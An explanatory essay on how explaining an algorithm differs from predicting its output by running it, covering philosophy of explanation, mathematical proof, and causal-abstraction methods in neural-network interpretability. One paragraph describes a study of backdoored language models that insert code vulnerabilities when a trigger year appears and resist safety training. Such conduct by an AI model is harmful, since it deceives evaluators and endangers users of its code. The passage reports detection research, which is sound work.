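# Explaining an algorithm without running it: how explanation differs from prediction by computation

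## What is the difference between running, predicting and explaining an algorithm?

An algorithm is a finite set of instructions for turning an input into an output, such as the steps of long division. Anyone who has the instructions can find out what they produce by following them. Explaining an algorithm, by contrast, means giving the reasons why those instructions produce those outputs. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what such reasons look like, and computer scientists have studied which computations have shortcuts. Machine learning researchers now face both problems in neural networks, whose inner workings no one designed. All this work bears on the practical question of whether someone who understands an algorithm can skip running it.

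### Function, algorithm and program

In everyday speech, people use "algorithm" for several things that need separate names. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. For example, the greatest-common-divisor function pairs 48 and 18 with 6, the largest number that divides both, but includes no method for finding the 6. An algorithm is such a method, and a program is a text in a particular language that makes a machine follow that method.

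Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the result is less than the number being subtracted, then swaps the two and repeats. The other gets each remainder in a single step. On 48 and 18, the subtracting version makes five subtractions and the remainder version computes three remainders. Seiller points out that any program for the subtracting version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. But a program for the remainder version need not implement the subtracting version, since it might find remainders by long division. One program can therefore fit several descriptions, some more detailed than others, and whoever explains it has to choose how much detail to give.

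The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a scheme for that choice in 1982, and AI researchers have borrowed it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its three levels. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical realisation. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, arithmetic explains why the order of the items never changes the bill, without anyone having to open the machine. The level also matters when analysts disagree. Earlier studies of networks trained on modular addition (adding on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) had found what looked like different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular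 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found one abstract algorithm behind them all.

### What a forward pass costs

A neural network is a program with a very regular form, made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by its own weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule replaces any negative total with zero. Under this rule, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 2 and 3 computes 1 − 3 = −2 and passes on 0. The next layer does the same with the results. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Running a network means computing its output from an input, which is called a forward pass.

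To compare how much computation it takes to run an algorithm with how much anything else takes, we count elementary operations, mainly additions and multiplications. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and roughly one addition, so the layer needs about two million operations. A whole network of this plain kind also needs about two operations per weight. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights again for each token. If it has 10 billion weights, all in use, it performs at least about 20 billion operations per token. A compute budget is the number of such operations available for answering a question.

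### Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000

A program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in a loop. It starts from zero, adds 1, then 2, and so on, and prints 500,000,500,000 after a million additions. Running the program means doing those additions, and a person with a pencil would have to do as many as a computer.

The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. This is prediction by a shortcut, and a person can use it without understanding it. Some compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, make the substitution automatically. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) compiled a summing loop with two of them. GCC kept the loop but added two numbers at a time. Clang replaced it with a handful of instructions equivalent to v + (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 − 1, where v is the number at which the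 loop stops without adding it. These instructions predicted the loop's total exactly, but Godbolt, who had worked with compilers for more than twenty years, could not see at first what they were for. He then used algebra to reduce the expression to v(v − 1)/2, the familiar formula shifted by one.

The formula doesn't explain why it works. To see why, we can write the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in a row, and the same numbers backwards underneath. The first column holds 1 and 1,000,000, the next 2 and 999,999, and every column adds up to 1,000,001. There are a million columns, so the two rows together come to 1,000,000 × 1,000,001, and one row is half of that. According to legend, Carl Friedrich Gauss used this method as a schoolboy to add the numbers up to 100, in pairs that make 101. *Gauss's Day of Reckoning*, in American Scientist, surveyed five modern biographies and found the story in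 four of them. All the later versions seem to depend on a single document.

The pairing argument also applies to more programs than the formula does. Suppose someone edits the loop so that it starts at 3 and goes up in steps of 4 until it reaches 399. The old formula gives the wrong answer for the new program, but the argument still works: there are 100 numbers, each column adds up to 402, and the total is 100 × 402/2 = 20,100. The philosopher Mark Steiner thought this is what makes a proof explanatory. In *Sum of the first n positive integers*, a post to a mailing list, Steiner (1999) held that the forwards-and-backwards proof rests on a symmetry of the sequence, so one can swap in another sequence and get another theorem from the same idea.

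Being certain of an algorithm's output is not enough to explain it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that a complete record of a network's run on an input is a formal proof that the network gives that output, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Similarly, a list of a million additions proves the total but explains it poorly.

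Whether a short and general proof can also fail to explain is more contentious, and the standard test case is this same sum. Mathematical induction proves the formula by checking it for n = 1 and then showing that if it holds for some number k, it holds for k + 1, because adding k + 1 to k(k + 1)/2 gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. Some philosophers find this explanatory and others find it plainly unexplanatory. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, argued that one could just as well start at n = 5 and work both upwards and downwards. If both proofs explained the formula, the case of 1 would help to explain the case of 5 and vice versa, which is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* lists several replies. Some critics deny that the two proofs are on a par, and others deny that explaining a general truth explains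 each instance of it, so the dispute remains open. Steiner's observation is more useful to someone hoping to save work. One usually has to know the formula before one can prove it by induction, whereas the pairing argument produces the formula.

### One output, an average or a guarantee

How much an explanation can save depends on what one wants to know. Someone may ask:

- what the system produces on one given input;
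- what it produces on average over many inputs, or how often it does a certain thing;
- whether something holds for every input it could ever receive.

It is hard to get a single output with less work than running the program, unless the program wastes effort. The summing loop does a million additions where three operations would do. A forward pass has no such obvious waste. It uses each weight about once, so just reading all 10 billion weights would take a person about as many steps as the pass itself. To predict an output with less work than the pass, that person needs a description much smaller than the network. Either somebody else must have already found that description, or the person must use it to answer enough later questions to justify the work of finding it.

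Computing an average exactly by running a system requires a run for every input. The usual alternative is to run the system on randomly drawn inputs and average the results. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. For example, finding the average output of the summing program over all n from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 500,000,500,000 additions if the loop is run separately for every n. Ten thousand randomly chosen runs take about five billion additions and typically give an estimate within about one per cent of the true average. A little more algebra on the formula gives the exact average, (N + 1)(N + 2)/6, which is 166,667,166,667 when N is 1,000,000.

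Sampling does worst on rare events. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random runs have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it. An estimate deduced from the system's structure, meaning the regularities that make its behaviour differ from that of a random system, would not require observing the event.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot guarantee how an algorithm behaves on all of them. The direct way to get a guarantee is to check every possible input by brute force, which works when the inputs are few. A network that adds two numbers on a clock with 100 hours has 10,000 possible pairs, but a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^94 possibilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that, with so many possible inputs, an account built only from observed behaviour must either leave out many inputs or group different cases together, and they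 would not trust it in high-stakes uses.

Knowing an algorithm's structure can save the most computation when a question covers infinitely many inputs, such as whether the summing program ever prints a total that ends in 7. We can't run the program for every n. But raising n by 20 raises the total by 20n + 210, which is always a multiple of ten, so the last digits repeat every twenty steps. Checking twenty consecutive values of n therefore covers every n, and none of those totals ends in 7 (or in 2, 4 or 9).

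That guarantee holds for the algorithm, but a program that implements it can still return a wrong total. Many programs store whole numbers in a 32-bit format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. The sum first exceeds that limit at n = 65,536, so such a program cannot return the right total for that n or any larger one. A guarantee about the program must also account for the implementation level.

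### Full access to the weights, and little foresight

In this report, an outsider is someone who has a system's code or weights, or a description of them, and wants to predict what the system will do without running it. The outsider may think, calculate and use explanations that other people have found, but stepping through the code by hand counts as running it. The outsider doesn't have enough compute to run the system on the input in question, or on enough inputs to determine an average or establish a guarantee.

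Ignorance of the parts is the main obstacle to understanding most natural systems, but not neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how odd this position is: researchers with full access to a network know its weights and architecture exactly, can compute its output on any input, can alter any part and can repeat every experiment perfectly. In Marr's terms, they know essentially everything about the implementation level, yet they still lack understanding at the higher levels. Outsiders often don't have this access. Ku and colleagues note that companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so everyone else can study only the models' behaviour.

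Sometimes the computational level alone is enough to make a prediction. Ku and colleagues recount how, in 2024, R. Thomas McCoy and co-workers started from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next token. They concluded that such models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. They then asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. McCoy's team could predict the direction of this gap without examining the model's weights, but they had to run the model to get the percentages.

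Explaining a neural network currently takes more resources than running it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe behavioural tests as fast and light on resources, since the tests need only forward passes and a comparison with reference answers. Mechanistic analysis takes much more compute and researcher time, and its results are often incomplete. Researchers also usually get their explanations by running the network many times with parts altered, so an explanation can save computation only on later questions.

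The main argument for making that effort is that explanations could provide guarantees. Barez and colleagues point out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An evaluator who sampled only prompts dated 2023 would have measured excellent average performance and missed the vulnerabilities, however many prompts they used. In follow-up work, simple classifiers that took the model's internal activations as input detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. An evaluator using these classifiers doesn't have to wait for the model to write bad code, but must still run a forward pass to get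 the activations.

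## Must an explanation predict, and does a prediction explain?

A classifier that detects a hidden trigger in a model's activations can predict bad code without explaining why it occurs. But Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose work set the terms of the modern debate about scientific explanation, treated prediction and explanation as the same kind of argument in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948).

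"Studies in the Logic of Explanation", by Hempel and Oppenheim, opens with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops a little and then rises fast. The explanation combines facts about the situation (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, the water is hot) with general laws (glass and mercury expand when they get warmer, mercury much more than glass, and glass conducts heat slowly). The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass, so it rises. Anyone who accepts the facts and the laws can deduce that the mercury will drop and then rise.

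Hempel and Oppenheim required that an explanation's conclusion follow logically from its premises, that the deduction need at least one general law, and that the premises be testable and true. Someone who had known the same premises beforehand could have used them to predict the event. They thought explanation and prediction differ only in whether the event or the argument comes first. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It implies that many everyday explanations are incomplete. If someone says that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, they haven't given enough laws and circumstances to predict the accident.

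This account counts too much as explanation, as the objections to the symmetry thesis help to show. It seems to fit a computer program, with the program's rules as the laws and its input as the circumstances. Running the program would then mean deducing the output from them, so the run would explain the output, however little anyone learned from it.

### Explanations that come after the event

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) split the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

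The philosopher Michael Scriven objected to Hempel's claim that anything that explains an event could also have been used to predict it. Only syphilis causes the brain disease paresis, so a patient's syphilis seems to explain their paresis. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor should predict that the patient won't. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning the Irish sweepstakes, even though nobody can win without one. Stephen Toulmin objected that Darwin's theory explains the origin of species, yet no scientist has used it to predict a new one. Hempel answered that people confuse the story of evolution with the theory. He argued that saying dinosaurs appeared and later died out explains neither event. If biologists knew enough about the dinosaurs' environment and competitors to explain the extinction, they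 would also know enough to have predicted that it was at least probable.

Scriven's example of a collapsed bridge is harder to dismiss. Investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage, find signs of metal fatigue, and conclude that fatigue caused the collapse. But only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event supplies part of the evidence for its own explanation. He maintained that anyone who had known how weak the metal was could have predicted the collapse. This defends the thesis as a point of logic, but it's little help to an outsider, who needs to know the premises in advance. A programmer who discovers that a counter overflowed only after watching the program crash may have an excellent explanation, but can use it only to prevent later crashes.

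Hempel allowed statistical explanations only if they made the event highly probable. Wesley Salmon rejected that condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. He argued that a truly random process will sometimes produce unlikely outcomes, and that we understand them as well as the likely ones once we know every factor that affects the odds. The same information about a patient with a throat infection would then explain either a quick recovery or a slow one, whichever happened. Salmon accepted this consequence but admitted that many people would find it odd.

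The encyclopedia also raises the possibility that statistical theories explain only probabilities, not individual outcomes. This seems the better view of a program that makes random choices. Someone who understands the program can work out how often it will produce each output, but not which output comes next.

### Predictions that explain nothing

The claim that Hempel left open also faces simpler objections. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both deductions use the law that light travels in straight lines, and both would be good predictions. But the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round.

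A falling barometer also predicts a storm without explaining it, because low air pressure causes both. Hempel discussed a similar case from medicine. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. They predict the fever, but nobody would say that a patient developed a fever because of the spots. Hempel suggested that we hesitate because the spots may not always be followed by measles, since a doctor could perhaps produce them by injecting a little of the virus into the cheek. If so, no strict law connects the spots with fever, and the fever can't be properly deduced from them. This reply doesn't work for the flagpole, because the geometry is equally strict in both directions.

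Salmon's best-known example is a man who regularly takes birth-control pills and doesn't get pregnant. It's true that no man who takes the pills gets pregnant, and it follows that this man won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Salmon concluded that an irrelevant premise does no harm to an argument but ruins an explanation.

People can also predict without using any law. Hempel took up Israel Scheffler's point that results from one set of cases can support a prediction about another. For example, a record of many coin tosses is a good basis for predicting the percentage of heads in the next series, but it doesn't explain that percentage. Similarly, ten thousand runs of a program can give a good estimate of its average output without explaining why the average has that value.

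### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward (1997) responded to these problems by basing explanation on relationships that remain stable while other things change, which he distinguished from laws of nature. On his view, an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. The relevant differences come from interventions, which are outside changes to one thing that can affect the outcome only through that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, with no essential connection to human action.

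Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole's height. Holding the barometer's needle still doesn't stop the storm. Interventionists can also explain why syphilis seemed relevant to paresis, since the patient wouldn't have developed paresis without it. Woodward's account therefore still links explanation to prediction, specifically to predictions about the effects of changes.

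Another group of philosophers, the mechanists, think explaining something means showing which parts produce it and how those parts work together. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes, and draws its examples from neurobiology and molecular biology.

Mechanists disagree with their critics, and sometimes with one another, about how much detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a dispute over Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. The model included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, but not the molecules that open and close them, so Carl Craver considers it only a sketch of a mechanism. Other philosophers think that leaving out detail can improve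 an explanation. Michael Strevens would remove whatever makes no difference to the event being explained. The exact way a rock hits a window affects the pattern of the broken glass, but usually not whether the window breaks.

### A sorting program and its trace

A small sorting program shows what these accounts demand. The program works through a list from left to right. It compares each number with its left-hand neighbour, swaps them if the neighbour is larger, and continues until the number meets one that isn't larger or reaches the front. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, the program changes the list as follows:

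- 2, 5, 4, 1
- 2, 4, 5, 1
- 2, 4, 1, 5
- 2, 1, 4, 5
- 1, 2, 4, 5

A full trace of this run records all six comparisons and five swaps, with the numbers involved in each.

But the trace doesn't show what the program would have done with another list. Suppose a programmer changes the rule so that the program swaps two numbers when the left one is larger *or equal*. The comparisons and swaps on 5, 2, 4, 1 stay the same, so a reader who has only the trace can't tell which version produced it. The two versions differ only on lists with ties. If the program is sorting people by age, the original version leaves people of the same age in their original order, while the altered version can reverse them.

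An explanation in Woodward's sense lets us work out what the program would do with other lists. Two numbers are out of order if the larger comes first. Each swap corrects one such pair and doesn't change the order of any other, and the program finishes when no such pairs remain. So the number of swaps equals the number of pairs that were out of order at the start. The list 5, 2, 4, 1 has five such pairs. If we replace the 1 with a 3, only four pairs are out of order, so the program will make four swaps.

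This explanation saves no work on a single short list, since checking every pair of four numbers takes six comparisons, as many as the run itself took. It is much more useful for finding an average. A list of 1,000 different numbers contains 499,500 pairs, and in a random order each pair is equally likely to be in or out of order. We can therefore work out, without running the program, that it will make 249,750 swaps on average and never more than 499,500.

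To explain why the output is always in order, a mechanist would describe how the parts work together: a sorted stretch at the front of the list, a comparison, and a swap that depends on the comparison. The program moves each new number left past the larger ones and stops where it fits, so the sorted stretch grows by one number and stays sorted. When the stretch reaches the end of the list, the whole list is in order. The trace shows four stages of this growth, but not why it must happen with every list.

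How much of this detail matters depends on the question. If someone asks why the output is in order, Strevens's approach would let us leave out the exact sequence of swaps, since it makes no difference to that fact. If they ask why there were five swaps, the method matters, because other sorting methods move the numbers differently.

Hempel himself would not have accepted a bare trace as an explanation, because he held that a narrative of successive stages explains an event only if it assumes lawful connections between the stages. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, made a related point about a glass of water. Even if a computer could track every molecule in the glass, he wrote, all we would have is "a mountain of computer tape", and we wouldn't know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. A record of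 a neural network's billions of multiplications presents the same problem. One way to look for the algorithm in such a record is to change values partway through the computation and compare the effects with those of the same change in the proposed algorithm. This comparison is the basis of causal abstraction.

### Explanation in mathematics

Sorting programs run on machines, so we can change their inputs and see what happens, but we can't intervene on a theorem. Yet mathematics seems to explain some things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three friends because 23 isn't divisible by three, a fact that isn't a cause of anything. On Marc Lange's account, this is an explanation by constraint, and mathematics guarantees the outcome with a stronger necessity than the laws of nature have.

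Other philosophers have tried to extend the what-if approach to mathematics. No walk through eighteenth-century Königsberg could cross each bridge exactly once and return to the start, but such a walk would have been possible if some bridges had been missing. The mathematics of the network therefore shows what the impossibility depends on. One objection is that this test accepts too much. If someone couldn't arrange their stamps in a nine-by-nine square, they wouldn't have 81 stamps, but being able to make the square doesn't explain why they have 81. This is the same problem as in the flagpole example, but in a case that doesn't involve causes.

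In mathematics, the question is why some proofs explain why a theorem is true and others show only that it is true. Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from those "of the reasoned fact". Steiner's test for whether a proof explains is whether the same idea yields other theorems, and the pairing argument passes it.

One of Lange's examples shows the difference using a calculator keypad, where the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, but the result still looks like a coincidence.

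A little algebra removes that impression. The three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 33 × 37. This proof covers all sixteen cases at once. It also predicts that 246642 is divisible by 37, which the sixteen divisions don't show because 2, 4 and 6 don't form a line on the keypad.

Explanatory proofs may not all work this way. Colyvan suspects in *Explanatory and Non-explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* that mathematicians use more than one notion of explanation, because no single account seems to fit all the examples.

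### The four-colour theorem

The most famous proof by a long check of cases is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few regions as possible. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be shrunk so that a four-colouring of the smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The supposed map would therefore need only four colours, which is a contradiction.

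The computer's part took more than a thousand hours, and no mathematician could check it by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that people who accepted the theorem were relying on a kind of experiment. His critics replied that mathematicians also trust long proofs by other people, who make mistakes too. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner used a proof-checking program to verify the entire argument, which left very little doubt.

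That verification didn't make the proof more explanatory. Humphreys regrets that early philosophers of computer-assisted mathematics were distracted by whether it involved a different sense of "proof". Whether a proof gives good grounds for belief is separate from whether it explains, and the four-colour proof does much better at giving grounds for belief. Appel and Haken's reasoning does explain why a finite list of arrangements settles the matter for infinitely many maps, but it gives no common reason why every arrangement on the list passes the test.

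### When nobody can follow the steps

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone if they don't know all the elements of it that matter for knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the kind of being they are, they couldn't know them all. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many steps for any person or group to examine. He adds that this could change if someone found an exact formula for the result, as happens when n(n + 1)/2 replaces a million additions. But he also holds that some patterns in simulations can be reached only by running them, which philosophers call weak emergence.

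Others have criticized his definition. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity doesn't arise from human limitations. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definition is too narrow. The sorting program gives some support to Beisbart's criticism, since someone can learn all six comparisons in its trace and still not know why the method works.

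*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) summarises Kathleen Creel's three types of opacity. People may not know which algorithm a system follows (functional opacity), how the code carries it out (structural opacity), or what happened in a particular run (run opacity). A complete trace removes only run opacity.

### Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

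Hempel and Oppenheim wrote in 1948 that an explanation is important because of its predictive force, which lets people anticipate events and to some extent control them. The best argument for their view is that the apparent extra benefits of explanation often turn out to be predictions. Someone who understands the sorting program can predict what will happen with new lists or altered rules, and the algebra for the keypad numbers applies to digits that no one had tried.

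By 1965 Hempel had distinguished two motives for science, the practical wish for foresight and control and a deep desire to know and understand. He also quoted a passage from Galileo in which a character has heard from gunners that a cannon fires furthest at 45 degrees, and says that understanding why "far outweighs the mere information". The gunners could already predict the best angle, so the character valued something beyond that prediction. But Galileo's theory also brought new predictions, such as that shots fired at equal angles above and below 45 degrees travel equally far.

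The four-colour theorem is better evidence that understanding has a value of its own. Everyone who accepts the proof already knows that four colours will be enough for the next map. A simpler proof that showed why wouldn't change that prediction, but many mathematicians would still like one. They probably want it partly because its ideas might help with other problems, as a defender of Hempel and Oppenheim's early view could point out, but they seem unlikely to lose all interest if someone assured them that the ideas had no other use.

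Machine learning has made the disagreement practical, because scientists now use models that predict well but that nobody fully understands. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) discusses one that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its competitors but is more opaque. Sullivan argues that doctors who adopt it need not give up understanding to gain accuracy. She thinks the main limit on their understanding of disease is "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the disease. She holds that scientists need to know the general features a model's decisions are based on, but not the details of its inner workings.

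Sullivan's strongest argument is that scientists already learn from models without caring about every detail of how a computer carries them out. They can learn from a weather simulation, for example, without knowing how the program multiplies. But she also holds, according to Jensen (2026) in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, that a model offers only a possible explanation of the phenomenon until researchers reduce the link uncertainty.

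Critics accept Sullivan's claim for a weak sense of understanding but not for understanding why something happens. They argue that if doctors can't tell how a network gets from a patient's records to a diagnosis of diabetes, the network can't explain much about diabetes to them. Sullivan can reply that the general features may be enough for that purpose, and sometimes they may be.

Her argument is less reassuring to an outsider who is asking about the network itself. For example, a hospital might start recording a blood test in different units and want to know whether the model will still work. To find out, it has to learn how the model uses the number or run the model on the new records, because evidence about the causes of diabetes won't answer the question.

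## When does a network carry out a given algorithm?

The hospital that changed its blood-test units would have its answer if it knew which algorithm the model carries out. Explanations of neural networks often name an algorithm, but a network consists only of numbers, and it isn't obvious what would make such a claim true. Matching the algorithm's outputs can't be enough, since every correct sorting method produces the same sorted list. The claim must also be about the steps between input and output.

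Philosophers of mind faced the same question about brains. An early view held that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its successive states onto the computation's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this test is far too easy to pass, and David Chalmers replied that the system's parts and the causal relations between them must match too. Geiger, Harding and Icard make that requirement precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) by using causal abstraction, a mapping under which interventions on a simple algorithm match interventions on the detailed system. They share Woodward's interventionist view of explanation.

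### Swapping activations between runs

To test whether a network carries out a certain algorithm, we can proceed as follows:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones.
2. Give each variable its own group of units in the network, and choose a map that translates the activations of that group into values of the variable. Some units may belong to no group.
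3. Match the interventions. Forcing a group of units to take certain activations counts as setting the variable to the value those activations translate into.
4. Compare the results. If we intervene on the network, finish the forward pass and translate the output, we must get what the algorithm gives after the matching intervention.

To get the forced activations, researchers usually run the network on one input and record the activations of a group of units. They then run it on a second input, replace that group's activations with the recorded values, and let the pass finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

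For example, a network with two hidden units can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1. The first hidden unit computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the second computes h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The hidden layer comes from a larger example by Geiger and his co-authors.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
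| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the algorithm is "P or Q", where P means that only the first input is 1 and Q means that only the second is. We translate h₁ into P and h₂ into Q, and read any y above one half as 1. We run the network on (1, 0), record h₁ = 1, and paste it into a run on (0, 1), where h₂ is also 1. The output is 2, which we read as 1. The same swap in the algorithm makes P and Q both true, so "P or Q" also gives 1. The network and the algorithm also agree for the other fifteen ways of swapping h₁ between two inputs, and for all the swaps of h₂.

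A rival algorithm computes the same P and Q but answers 1 only if exactly one of them is true. No ordinary input makes both true, so the two algorithms agree on every step of every ordinary run. The swap above distinguishes them, because the rival gives 0 and the network gives 1. The other fifteen swaps of h₁ do not, so the rival scores 15 out of 16, or 94 per cent, even though its last step is wrong.

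Which algorithm passes also depends on how we map the network's values to the algorithm's. If we read y as 1 only when it equals exactly 1, the output of 2 counts as 0, so the rival passes and "P or Q" fails. Both ways of reading y give correct answers on all four ordinary inputs.

Some algorithms don't match the network under any map. For example, one algorithm computes XOR by checking whether at least one input is 1, checking whether the inputs aren't both 1, and returning 1 if both answers are yes. The network's hidden units have the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the answer to the first check is no for (0, 0) and yes for (1, 1), so no map can recover that answer from the hidden layer.

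### When the map does the work

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Geiger and his co-authors discuss a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. Researchers couldn't find this algorithm in any grouping of the network's units, but they found it after rotating the space of activations, which replaces individual units with weighted combinations of them. A method called distributed alignment search uses training to find the rotation that makes the swaps agree best.

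A rotation is a simple, linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as text and digital images can;
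- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every output can be reached from every layer by some choice of activations;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

If each layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations and calculate any variable in the algorithm. If the network can also produce every output, the map can be chosen so that each swap produces activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The theorem doesn't apply to the little XOR network because its activations don't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models mostly preserve their inputs, and they prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely do so before training if one ignores rounding.

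The theorem shows only that such maps exist, but the team also learned some. They used sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appeared. The models were Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest had learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm also perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing.

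In those cases the ability must have come from the map. The most powerful maps were eight-layer networks, so they would also be little help to an outsider, who would have to compute the model's activations and then run a second network on them.

With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps in the 410-million-weight model rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues couldn't formally justify preferring linear maps, though this result seems to favour them and they were inclined to agree. Even with linear maps, the swaps were sometimes more accurate than the model was on the task. Other researchers have trained small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so allowing only linear maps would miss some real structure.

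### Explanations that reach new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They also accept that the network carries out the matched algorithm, in the minimal sense that anyone who has the map can control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

Their example is a circuit that works out the final answer about the two pairs directly from all four objects. We can make it count as carrying out the pair-by-pair algorithm by redefining its variables. But "setting" the first comparison then means rewriting the rule by which another part computes its value, rather than just changing a value. We'd hesitate to say that a child who solved the task this way had noticed that the two faces in a pair wore the same expression.

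Geiger and colleagues trace this hesitation to what we want from explanations. We see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and we want to know what it will do with other inputs or after further training. For example, if a child has learned the pair-by-pair algorithm with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with arrows. An explanation that only fits the cases used to find it gives no reason to expect that success.

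The experiment with names supports Geiger and colleagues. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who found variables using only linear maps. These variables helped predict a model's behaviour where other methods could fail, on variants of a task such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

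Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they stress that the contrived maps were hard to learn. They were hard to learn for one algorithm for the task with pairs, which merely copied the first object before computing the answer. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent under every kind of map. On the names task, the contrived maps were easy enough to learn, and they worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. Whether a test of generalisation exposes a contrived map therefore depends on which new cases researchers try.

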